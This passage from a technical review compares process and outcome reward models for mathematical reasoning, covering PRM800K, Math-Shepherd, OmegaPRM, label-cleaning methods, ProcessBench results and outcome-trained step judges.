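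Reward models trained on step labels outperformed those trained on whole-solution labels at every training set size, with each model choosing among 500 solutions. The most informative comparison is between the large PRM's step labels and its whole-solution verdicts, because the same model supplied both and they differ only in detail. It shows that marking where a solution goes wrong helps train a better reward model. Lightman and colleagues say this is because step labels make credit assignment easier, which means working out which part of a failed solution caused the failure. On hard problems most solutions contain an error, so a label that only marks a solution as wrong provides little information.

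The large PRM's whole-solution verdicts also trained better reward models than the final-answer check did, though step labels beat both. The team's explanation is that the large PRM could reject false positives, which they think are unusually common in MATH. They consider the large PRM's verdicts the more relevant baseline for outcome supervision in general, but leave readers to decide. For developers choosing how to train on problems with checkable answers, the final-answer check seems the better baseline because it needs no step labels.

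The experiment fixes the confounds but moves somewhat away from the original question. Its labels came from a much larger model that had learned from human labels, so the experiment tests human judgement only indirectly. It also compares the methods at equal numbers of solutions rather than equal cost, even though outcome labels are far cheaper.

Lightman and colleagues used the same arrangement to estimate that active learning made labelling 2.6 times as data-efficient. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 solutions to each problem. They then built training sets in which 80% of the solutions were the most convincing wrong ones and 20% were the most convincing of the rest, and the large PRM labelled them all. They got the figure of 2.6 by comparing the slopes of lines fitted to the results with and without selection. The result for the largest selected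 set fell somewhat below its line, and they suggest that taking 200 solutions from a pool of 1,000 left too little variety.

They also tried retraining the small selecting PRM as labels accumulated. Training became unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better than those trained without this step. This is awkward because they had retrained the large PRM between rounds throughout the collection of PRM800K. They still expected some form of retraining to help, but acknowledged that they had no concrete evidence.

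### Questions the models had not seen

MATH problems appear on many websites, and GPT-4's training data probably included some of them. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the large-scale comparison on exams published after that data was compiled. Three were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American students take for college-level courses, and the others were the AMC 10 and AMC 12 mathematics competitions. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question.

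| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The paper's text gives 224 questions, but the rows of its table add up to 234. The PRM came first on every exam, including chemistry and physics, although it was trained only on labelled mathematics. It beat the ORM by nine points, partly because the ORM was weak and did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams. The PRM beat the stronger alternative on each exam by two to five questions. These leads are small individually but total about 13 questions, and memorised answers are unlikely to explain them.

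### Does the amount of supervision explain the disagreement?

Lightman and colleagues think the two studies are compatible. In their small-scale results, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision became the better method as the number of labelled solutions grew. On this account, DeepMind had too few step labels to see the advantage.

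The amounts of data are consistent with this explanation. OpenAI had about 48 times as many step-labelled solutions as DeepMind. DeepMind trained its ORM on roughly 440 solutions for every one that annotators labelled, while the ratio at OpenAI was about 16 to 1, assuming its ORM covered all 12,000 training problems. DeepMind also built its PRM by slightly adjusting a finished ORM, which was unlikely to produce a very different reward model.

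But the studies also used different problems, and difficulty is a serious rival explanation. If outcome labels provide little information on hard problems because nearly every solution fails, they should provide more on GSM8K, where many succeed. Havrilla and colleagues' finding that ORMs judge steps better on easier tasks supports this explanation. But OpenAI's PRM was ahead even on the easiest fifth of its problems, and DeepMind's PRM gained no advantage over the ORM on harder ones. On 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, Uesato and colleagues measured a final-answer error of 67.7% with the PRM, 65.4% with the ORM and 67.6% with majority voting. This result is weak evidence because neither reward model had been trained on MATH.

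A later experiment comes closer to separating the two explanations. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* compares an ORM and a PRM that were both trained on PRM800K, starting from the same small models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each chose among 16 solutions per problem. The PRM did better on both GSM8K and MATH, so step labels can help with easy problems when there are enough labels. This supports the explanation from quantity, but the training data may have put the ORM at a disadvantage. Only about one solution in seven in PRM800K ends correctly, an imbalance that led OpenAI to train its own ORM on other data. The smaller ORM did worse than majority voting, which suggests that the imbalance did hurt it.

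A large quantity of step labels isn't sufficient either. When the same work extended the comparison to 14 subjects, including law and health, using step labels from a language model instead of people, the ORM and the PRM performed about equally. One proposed reason is noise in the machine labels. Another is that a PRM has more chances to misjudge a step in a longer solution. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about these misjudgements, a PRM's expected error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays within a fixed bound. The measurements support this only weakly for an ordinary PRM. Across subjects, the correlation between the average number of steps and the gain over majority voting was −0.058 for the PRM, which is close to zero, and 0.316 for the ORM.

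The disagreement is probably due mostly to the amount of supervision and partly to the difficulty of the problems. Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI tested the effect of supervision directly by varying the number of human step labels on GSM8K while keeping the model fixed. The two studies also measured different things, since OpenAI graded its chosen solutions only by their final answers and had no equivalent of DeepMind's trace error. OpenAI's 78.2% therefore includes any solution that reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

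### A generator that never changed

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI never trained their generator with reinforcement learning, and this limit of their experiments mattered more later. The paper's claim of a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better, is therefore based only on reranking.

The public announcement obscured this limit. Lightman and co-authors wrote there that process supervision "directly trains the model" to produce reasoning that humans endorse, but in their published experiments the step labels trained only reward models. Of the two studies, only DeepMind's used human step labels to train a generator by reinforcement learning. It had labels on just 1,560 solutions, and its ORM worked at least as well as the PRM trained on those labels.

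## Math-Shepherd and step labels without annotators

Few groups could afford to repeat OpenAI's labelling effort. In December 2023, Wang and colleagues showed that a language model could produce step labels if people supplied only the problems and their final answers. They called both the method and the resulting PRM Math-Shepherd. They judged a step by how often solutions that continued from it reached the right answer, much as game-playing programs can judge a position by playing many games from it to the end and counting the wins.

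### How a completer labels a step

The labelling goes as follows:

1. The generator writes a solution, and a program splits it into steps.
2. A model called the completer receives the problem and the solution up to the step in question, and finishes the solution N times. It samples its words at random, so the continuations differ.
3. A program compares the N final answers with the reference answer.
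4. The number of matches determines the label.

Let *a*ⱼ be the final answer of continuation *j* and *a*\* the reference. The hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds:

$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The soft label is the share that succeed:

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*)$$

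The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't. If three continuations out of eight reach the right answer, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 3/8, or 0.375. Either number can replace a human label in the PRM's training loss.

Nobody reads the step to label it. At the last step there is nothing left to complete, so the label is the result of checking the final answer. A PRM trained this way therefore learns from the same information as an ORM. The extra computation estimates where in a solution the chance of success was lost.

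### Chance of success and correctness

A Monte Carlo label estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from a given point in a solution. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* describes this as the job of a value model, whereas a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct. In the problem about Beth's cookies, a completer given the false line 8 × 12 = 86 may redo the multiplication, get 96 and finish with the right answer. The false line then gets a hard label of 1 because a continuation from it succeeded.

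The size of such errors follows from simple probability. If each continuation succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Suppose the completer recovers from a wrong step 20% of the time on one problem, and on a much harder problem succeeds from a correct step only 10% of the time:

| Case | Error in the hard label | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
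| Wrong step, 20% recovery | Labelled correct | 59% | 83% |
| Correct step, 10% success | Labelled wrong | 66% | 43% |

With more continuations, more correct steps on hard problems get labeled correct, but so do more wrong steps. Soft labels avoid this trade-off, but as N grows they converge to 0.2 for the wrong step and 0.1 for the correct one, so the wrong step still gets the higher label.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a step with only one or two successful continuations. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, argue that a single success is enough to count the reasoning so far as correct, except when that success is a false positive. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which covers problems that include images, found that such steps are usually wrong, that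 the completer recovered from them by luck or self-correction, and that they harm training.

Its analysis shows how wrong labels do damage in a simplified model where each label is flipped with probability η. Let *q* be the true probability that a step is correct, and suppose the PRM already predicts it exactly. Each label still pushes the PRM's parameters one way or the other, and the expected squared size of the push is proportional to

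$$(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q) + \eta$$

With clean labels (η = 0), a step that is 99% certain to be correct contributes 0.0099, so it has little effect on the PRM. If a tenth of the labels are flipped, the same step contributes about 0.106, nearly eleven times as much, and the increase is due entirely to label noise.

Monte Carlo labels also depend on which model completes the solution, although a step's correctness does not. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* labelled steps from PRM800K's test portion with seven models from the Qwen family. The hard labels matched the human ones only 61.0% to 66.5% of the time. Larger models did not match them more often, and one with 32 billion parameters (63.1%) did worse than one with 1.5 billion (66.5%). This is plausible because a stronger model solves more hard problems from correct steps but also recovers from more wrong ones.

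### Math-Shepherd's labels and its reranking results

Wang and colleagues labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, with N = 8 continuations per step. Their completer was Llemma-7B, a small open model trained on mathematical text. If a solution has six steps on average, the whole set required about 21 million continuations.

Math-Shepherd checked its labels against 160 GSM8K steps marked by hand. The hard labels agreed with the manual ones 86% of the time at N = 4, and agreement fell at larger N as more wrong steps were labeled correct. With so few steps, the margin of error is about five percentage points. The check also covered only the easier of the two datasets, which may explain much of the gap between 86% and the 61% to 67% on PRM800K's competition problems.

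The reranking test used 256 solutions per problem from each of three open models further trained on mathematics. The figures are the percentages of problems solved.

| Generator | Test | Majority voting | ORM | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
| LLaMA2-70B | MATH-500 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| Llemma-34B | GSM8K | 82.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| Llemma-34B | MATH-500 | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 |
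| DeepSeek-67B | GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B | MATH-500 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 |

Math-Shepherd beat the ORM in every row, by 0.7 to 1.4 points on GSM8K and by 1.7 to 4.1 points on MATH. The wider gap on harder problems fits Havrilla and colleagues' finding that ORMs judge steps better on easier tasks. Math-Shepherd's step labels relied only on the answer key, so its lead also suggests that OpenAI could have gained some of its PRM's advantage without human judgement.

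Wang and colleagues also reported that Math-Shepherd chose better solutions than a PRM trained on PRM800K. They attributed this to two differences between the datasets. PRM800K's solutions came from GPT-4, so a PRM trained on them may misjudge the different style of the smaller open models in this test, and Math-Shepherd's dataset was about four times as large. The comparison shows that many automatic labels on solutions like those being judged can be more useful than fewer human labels on different ones, but not that the automatic labels are more accurate. In later tests of error-finding, including one in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models*, PRMs trained on human labels did better.

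### Math-Shepherd in reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues then ran the experiment that OpenAI had left for later, training two small generators with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The rewards came from the PRM in one version and from an ORM in the other. Each figure below is the percentage of problems solved with one solution per problem.

| Generator | Test | Before | PPO with ORM | PPO with Math-Shepherd |
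|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | GSM8K | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B | MATH | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |

Step rewards produced higher accuracy each time, so a PRM trained on noisy labels can still be useful for training. But PPO with the ORM achieved between 61% and 67% of the same improvement. For Mistral-7B on MATH, using Math-Shepherd to select among many solutions raised accuracy by 10.5 points, from 33.0% to 43.5%, while using it for reinforcement learning added 4.4 points.

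Wang is also among the authors of *DeepSeek-R1*, so DeepSeek's later decision against process rewards came from a team with first-hand experience of them.

### OmegaPRM and the search for the first error

Labelling every step separately is wasteful if the aim is to supervise only up to the first error. OmegaPRM, a method from Luo and colleagues at Google, finds that error by binary search instead. Suppose a solution has eight steps and the first error is in step 7. The completer starts from the midpoint, after step 4. If any continuation succeeds, the method treats the first four steps as correct and moves to the second half. Some continuations also succeed from the point after step 6, but none do after step 7, so three checks locate the error. For a solution of M steps with *k* continuations per check, the total number of continuations grows in proportion to *k* log M instead of *k*M.

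The saving depends on correct labels. If the completer recovers even once from an error in the first half, the search moves to the second half and cannot return. At the 20% recovery rate in the earlier example, this would happen 83% of the time with eight continuations, the number Luo and colleagues used. They reduced the risk by having the generator attempt each problem 32 times beforehand and discarding problems it always or never solved.

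They also reused the continuations. Every continuation with a wrong answer is itself a new flawed solution, so the program stores it in a branching tree of partial solutions and may later search it for its own first error. To decide which to search next, it computes a score for a continuation *r* from a partial solution *s*:

$$Q(s,r) = \alpha^{\,1-\text{MC}(s)} \cdot \beta^{\,\text{len}(r)/L}$$

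MC(*s*) is the soft label of the partial solution, len(*r*) is the length of the continuation in tokens, and the constants are α = 0.5, β = 0.9 and L = 500. A wrong continuation of 500 tokens scores 0.83 if seven out of eight attempts from the same point succeeded, and 0.49 if only one did. Luo and colleagues based this preference on OpenAI's preference for convincing wrong solutions. They favored failures where success was likely because these probably contain an avoidable mistake. The program also adds a bonus for points it has seldom visited.

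With the same amount of computation, labelling every step produced 200,000 labels and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, or 75 times as many. The tree probably accounts for much of the increase, because the search divided solutions into about 16 pieces, and binary search alone only reduces the number of checks from 16 to four. Labels from the same tree share much of their text, so 75 times as many labels don't necessarily carry 75 times as much information. Luo and colleagues trained on a random 1.5 million of the OmegaPRM labels.

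The pieces had roughly equal numbers of tokens and could begin or end mid-sentence, because Luo and colleagues suspected that steps didn't need meaningful boundaries. A human labeller could hardly rate such fragments, but a completer can continue a solution from any point.

The main result is a rise from 51% to 69.4% on MATH-500 for a version of Google's Gemini Pro. Most of that gain came from sampling 64 solutions and taking a majority vote, which reached 67.2% without a PRM. Weighting the votes by OmegaPRM's scores added 2.2 points, or 11 problems. A PRM trained on PRM800K reached 67.6%, nine problems fewer than OmegaPRM. For the open model Gemma 2 27B, the figures were 54.7% with plain voting, 57.2% with PRM800K and 58.2% with OmegaPRM. Chance could account for some of these small differences, and GPT-4's style may again have put PRM800K at a disadvantage.

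Later work tried to shorten the search further. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) examined 22,000 wrong solutions and found that the position of the first error was strongly related to the problem's difficulty. Its search therefore starts at a point chosen by difficulty instead of at the midpoint, which cuts the number of checks from three to two in one example.

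### Cleaning the labels

A wrong step can be labeled correct when the completer fixes the mistake and still reaches the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling* uses a language model as a judge to find these corrections. The judge reads each continuation that reached the right answer, and if the continuation got there by revising the step under evaluation, it counts as a failure for that step. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as completer, this raised agreement with PRM800K's human labels from 61.0% to 68.2%, or to 71.0% with a larger judge.

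The judge can't help with correct steps whose continuations failed because the problem was hard, since a failed continuation doesn't show which step was at fault. A further stage deals with these by training a PRM on the filtered labels. Where the PRM's score differs from a label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label, and the PRM is trained again. The threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1 over three rounds.

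Two examples show the effect. In a base-3 subtraction problem, a PRM trained on the uncleaned labels gave only 40.3 out of 100 to a correct conversion of 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10. After both stages, the score was 89.1. In the second example, a solution treated 481, which is 13 × 37, as a prime number. The score for this step fell from 88.9 to 35.8.

The researchers measured the overall gain on ProcessBench, a set of human-checked solutions in which a model must find the first wrong step. The F1 score, which combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, rose from 30.4 with uncleaned labels to 44.3 after the judge's filtering and 57.4 after retraining. The retraining rule is based on the assumption that few wrong labels remain after filtering, which is hard to reconcile with an agreement of at most 71% with human labels. A PRM that replaces labels with its own scores could also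 reinforce its own mistakes, though the rise in F1 suggests that it corrected more mistakes than it introduced.

The benefit for choosing solutions was smaller. Averaged over four sets of problems, the uncleaned PRM's choice among eight solutions was right 71.5% of the time, below the generator's 72.7% with a single attempt. The cleaned PRM reached 75.9%, almost the same as majority voting at 75.8%.

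In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) instead adjusted each label for the difficulty of the problem. They estimated how often the completer solves the problem from scratch and divided the step's soft label by that rate, capping the result at 1. In the earlier example, the wrong step had a soft label of 0.2 and the correct step had 0.1. If the completer solves the wrong step's problem 80% of the time and the correct step's problem 10% of the time, the adjusted labels are 0.25 and 1, so the correct step now has the higher label. Ding and colleagues applied the adjustment only near the apparent first error, where they found most of the mistakes in locating the first error.

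They tested their method on ProcessBench as a stand-in for their own unlabelled data. It cut the share of noisy samples from 56.2% to 19.1% with one completer and from 51.8% to 29.4% with another, partly by leaving out problems that the completer usually fails. The cleaner data therefore contains fewer of the hard problems on which correct steps are most difficult to recognise.

A third approach is to discard doubtful cases. The Qwen team kept a solution only when a large language model, asked to judge the steps directly, placed the first error at the same step as the Monte Carlo labels did. This left about 40% of 860,000 solutions. On unfiltered data the Qwen team found little difference between hard and soft labels, but on filtered data hard labels were clearly better. Luo and colleagues had found the reverse without this kind of filter, with 70.1% accuracy on steps for soft labels and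 63.3% for hard ones.

### The answer key and the cost of computation

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs people to supply each problem and its correct answer, which rules out open-ended tasks. A wrong reference answer also makes the labels wrong, since sound steps get 0 and steps that lead to the false answer get 1. Ding and colleagues found that adding certain machine-written problems made their PRM much worse, and suspected that many of those problems were unsolvable or had incorrect answers.

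Monte Carlo labelling tends to mark every step correct when a solution reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning, and neither a correct answer key nor more sampling can fix this. Ding and colleagues list this as a limitation, and their procedure treats solutions to easier problems as flawless if the final answer is right, without checking the steps. In a sample of 60 errors, their PRM detected 15 of 20 calculation mistakes but only 9 of 20 logical ones and 10 of 20 misunderstandings of a concept.

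Math-Shepherd replaces annotators' wages with spending on computation. Labelling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step takes 80 continuations. Wang and colleagues named this expense as a limitation, though they judged it far below the cost of human annotation. By 2025 the cost of computing labels had fallen a long way. Ding and colleagues built a set of 197,000 solutions in 374.5 GPU hours, or about two days on one machine with eight GPUs. They stepped through many solutions in parallel and avoided tree search, because each check in a tree has to wait for the result of the one before. Even at $5 per GPU hour, the set would have cost less than $1,900. People would need about 15,000 hours to label as many solutions at 278 seconds each, the time recorded for OpenAI's published example.

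## Tests of finding the wrong step

Cheap step labels are useful only if they are accurate enough, and best-of-N can't show whether they are because it checks only the final answer of the chosen solution. A PRM can therefore do well without identifying a single wrong step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more direct test, in which a model is given a solution and must identify the first wrong step or say that there is none.

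### How ProcessBench works

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions to problems from the test sets of GSM8K (400 solutions), MATH (1,000) and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (1,000 each). Twelve open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family wrote the solutions, half of which reach the right answer. Some models started a new step every line and others only after a long paragraph, so one of the twelve, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then redivided all the solutions into steps of similar size.

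One problem is to find the whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208° in its second step. Its third step omits a minus sign, giving cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so the solution arrives at cos 28°. The correct *n* is 152. A model gets credit only for identifying the third step. ProcessBench ignores later steps because it is hard to call a valid deduction from a false premise right or wrong.

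The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics, but many of the problems were hard even for them. Zheng and colleagues therefore showed them the reference solutions, which OpenAI had withheld from its labellers. Three annotators checked each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The team dropped a solution if no three of the five agreed. This removed about 30% of solutions, so the test leaves out many cases on which experts differ. The hardest part may still contain wrong labels, since the first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 95.9% of the flawless GSM8K ones.

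The score, F1, combines two accuracies. Let *a*ₑ be the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the first error, and *a*꜀ the share of flawless solutions that it passes. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}$$

A PRM that the team trained on PRM800K found the first error in 29.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions and passed 86.1% of the flawless ones. Its F1 is 2 × 29.8 × 86.1 ÷ (29.8 + 86.1) = 44.3, compared with a simple average of 58.0. F1 is low when either rate is low, so a model that passed every solution would have an F1 of 0 despite a simple average of 50. The overall ProcessBench score is the average of the F1 scores on its four subsets.

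The annotations also show how often best-of-N can miss wrong steps. Among solutions with right answers, 3.5% had a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A PRM should give such a solution a low score, but in best-of-N this may lose a right answer.

### Four sources of step labels

In January 2025 the Qwen team used both kinds of test to compare label sources in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. The team trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, separately on four datasets. One was PRM800K, without the problems that appear in the test. Two contained the same 860,000 solutions, one with Monte Carlo labels and the other with labels from a larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which judged each step directly. The fourth was Math-Shepherd's published data. The best-of-8 column gives the average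 percentage of problems solved across seven problem sets.

| Step labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | ProcessBench average | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
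| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |

Process reward models trained on human labels were the best at finding wrong steps, even with the fewest training samples. The human labels all came from MATH problems, but the advantage over Monte Carlo labels was largest on the harder OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

The two Monte Carlo PRMs failed on hard problems in opposite ways. On OlympiadBench, the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data passed nearly everything, including 93.8% of the flawless solutions, and found the first error in only 7.4% of the flawed ones. The one trained on Qwen's data raised many false alarms, passing only 41.3% of the flawless solutions, and found the first error in only 12.7% of the flawed ones. Monte Carlo labeling encourages these false alarms because it marks many correct steps on hard problems as wrong.

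The fairest comparison in the table is between the judge's labels and Qwen's Monte Carlo labels, because both were applied to the same solutions. The human labels were applied to different solutions, written by GPT-4, so their ten-point lead over the judge can't all be attributed to the labeller. ProcessBench may also favour PRM800K, because in both datasets people marked the first error in a solution.

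### Why best-of-8 nearly reversed the order

In best-of-8, the first three rows of the table rank in the opposite order. Math-Shepherd's data is last on both tests. Majority voting scored 66.2%, higher than all four PRMs and the three in the Qwen team's preliminary trials, which scored between 64.4% and 65.5%.

The reversal in best-of-8 is less solid than the ProcessBench result. Only 1.6 points separate the best PRM from the worst. On Minerva Math, one of the seven problem sets, the PRM trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels scored 41.9% and the one trained on human labels scored 37.1%. That difference accounts for about two-thirds of the Monte Carlo PRM's overall lead. Still, a 16-point advantage in finding errors produced no gain in best-of-8, and the Qwen team offers three connected reasons.

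First, generators often reach right answers through flawed steps. The team had people check right-answer solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the generator used in the best-of-8 test. The share with flawed reasoning rose with problem difficulty, as it had in ProcessBench. A strict PRM gives these solutions low scores and sometimes picks a wrong answer instead.

Second, weak PRMs fail to flag solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, and this raises their best-of-8 scores. ProcessBench has 521 such solutions. The reported percentages imply that the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data caught the error in about 19 of them, and that the one trained on PRM800K's human labels caught it in about 174, still missing two-thirds.

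The third reason is that many PRMs mainly score the answer. For four published PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's own, the final step, which usually states the answer, had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. When a solution's score is the product or minimum of its step scores, the lowest one counts most, so these PRMs work much like outcome models. Training on Monte Carlo labels encourages this, because the label for the last step depends only on whether the answer is correct.

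The team multiplied together each PRM's step scores. This rule favors human labels over Monte Carlo labels, so it doesn't explain the reversal.

### Consensus filtering

The Monte Carlo method and the judge make different mistakes, so the Qwen team kept only the solutions where the two methods agreed on the first error, about 40% of the 860,000. A PRM trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The three PRMs hardly differed in best-of-8.

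The team started with 3 million samples for its released PRMs and kept 1.5 million. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, 17 points above the same base model trained on PRM800K, and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 78.3. In best-of-8, the smaller version solved 67.6% of problems, finally beating majority voting, by 1.4 points. It also caught about 290 of the 521 wrong steps in solutions that reached the right answer.

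By early 2025, a model trained on machine labels could find errors better than one trained on PRM800K, on a test that human experts had labeled. But the machine labels required nearly six times as many samples, an answer key and a strong judge. Filtering probably also removes many hard problems, because the two methods are most likely to disagree on those.

### Math-Shepherd's claim against PRM800K

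Math-Shepherd outperformed the PRM trained on PRM800K in Wang and colleagues' reranking comparison, but the PRM800K model may have been at a disadvantage because it was trained on GPT-4 solutions, which differed in style from the solutions being reranked. The Qwen experiments remove that disadvantage, because neither PRM800K nor Math-Shepherd contains solutions by the Qwen generators.

Math-Shepherd's advantage then disappears. With the 7-billion-parameter generator, its data gave 64.3% in best-of-8, against 64.9% for PRM800K. With a 72-billion-parameter generator, the figures were 69.5% and 69.4%, and in a best-of-64 test on six sets of problems they were 54.9% and 55.2%. PRM800K was much better at finding errors, scoring 56.5 against Math-Shepherd's 28.9. Wang and colleagues' result was therefore probably due to the match between training data and generator, and it doesn't show that Monte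 Carlo labels identify wrong steps as well as people do.

### Reasoning models as judges

A general language model can take the test without being trained as a PRM. Zheng and colleagues gave models the solution with numbered paragraphs and asked for the number of the first wrong one. GPT-4o scored 61.9, and OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. These models can work through a step before judging it, whereas an ordinary PRM outputs a score straight away.

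In *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025), Feng, Chen and colleagues ran the same test on later reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.5 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored 83.7, compared with 49.3 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model of the same size as QwQ. Both reasoning models scored higher than the Qwen team's best PRM. Feng and colleagues describe them as trained without step-level supervision and conclude that learning to solve problems also teaches a model to judge steps.

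Models judge solutions better on problems they can solve themselves. According to the published counts, R1 judged 82% of solutions correctly when it could solve the problem and 69% when it could not. Difficulty explains part of this gap, since a hard problem is harder both to solve and to mark. But a gap remains within the Olympiad-level sets. On OlympiadBench, for example, the figures are 80% and 71%.

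Feng and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on about 17,000 problems, with rewards that depended on the final answer. The model's ProcessBench score rose along with its accuracy. On GSM8K and MATH, the score climbed steeply in the first 80 training steps, while accuracy improved more slowly. This is the most direct evidence that error-finding can improve without step labels, but it comes from one run of one small model. Part of the early rise may also have come from the base model learning to follow instructions and report an answer in the right form, which reinforcement learning could teach it before it taught any mathematics.

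Giving a model its own solution as a reference helped Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model, but not the reasoning models R1 and QwQ. Feng and colleagues report that Qwen's score rose from 45.1 to 63.9, although the four scores they print for the 63.9 result average only 58.8. R1's score fell from 83.5 to 81.1, and QwQ's fell from 83.7 to 83.0.

These models scored high on ProcessBench but did not judge their own work reliably. On one problem from a Chinese mathematics Olympiad, QwQ wrote 64 solutions and approved 55 of them. Two of those 55 were correct, compared with three of all 64, so its approval carried no useful information. Feng and colleagues credit R1 with better judgement on the same problem because 10 of the 39 solutions it approved were correct (26%). But 19 of R1's 64 solutions were correct (30%), so approving at random would have worked as well. Weaker models wrote the solutions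 in ProcessBench, most of which are under ten steps long. A strong model can spot mistakes in those solutions more easily than its own mistakes on a problem it can't solve.

### Training a step judge on outcomes

PRMs that write out their reasoning before they label a step are called generative PRMs. Their makers had usually trained them on step labels or on a stronger model's judgements. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained one with neither. Their method, TIPS, works as follows:

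1. The model reads a problem and a finished solution, and writes out its thoughts about the solution.
2. It labels each step as valid or invalid.
3. It gives a verdict on the whole solution.
4. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the known outcome and 0 if it doesn't. The step labels earn nothing.

GRPO then reinforces everything the model wrote in the better-rewarded attempts, including the step labels. It therefore also reinforces careful checking if that leads to better verdicts.

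With 3,200 solutions labelled only by outcome, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, went from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. A version of the same model that doesn't produce long reasoning went from 63.8 to 77.7. Fan and colleagues compared these with other recent judges:

| Judge | Source of step supervision | ProcessBench average |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | none, prompted only | 87.9 |
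| TIPS, 4B reasoning model | outcomes only | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | none, prompted only | 79.4 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | none, prompted only | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo labels and a judge | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-32B, generative | Monte Carlo labels and a stronger model | 77.6 |
| SCAN's method, 4B model | Monte Carlo labels | 61.7 |
| ThinkPRM-14B, generative | human labels and a stronger model | 59.1 |
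| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | human labels | 56.5 |

The top score, 87.9, dates from December 2024. The table leaves out the strongest reasoning models of late 2026, so current models may score higher.

The non-reasoning model had to write out its reasoning to gain much from training. When Fan and colleagues had it output its labels directly, training raised its score by only 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

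They also offer a theoretical explanation. Let *Y* be the true step labels, *D* the true outcome, *R* what the model knows before it starts to reason, and *Z* the reasoning that it writes. Then

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

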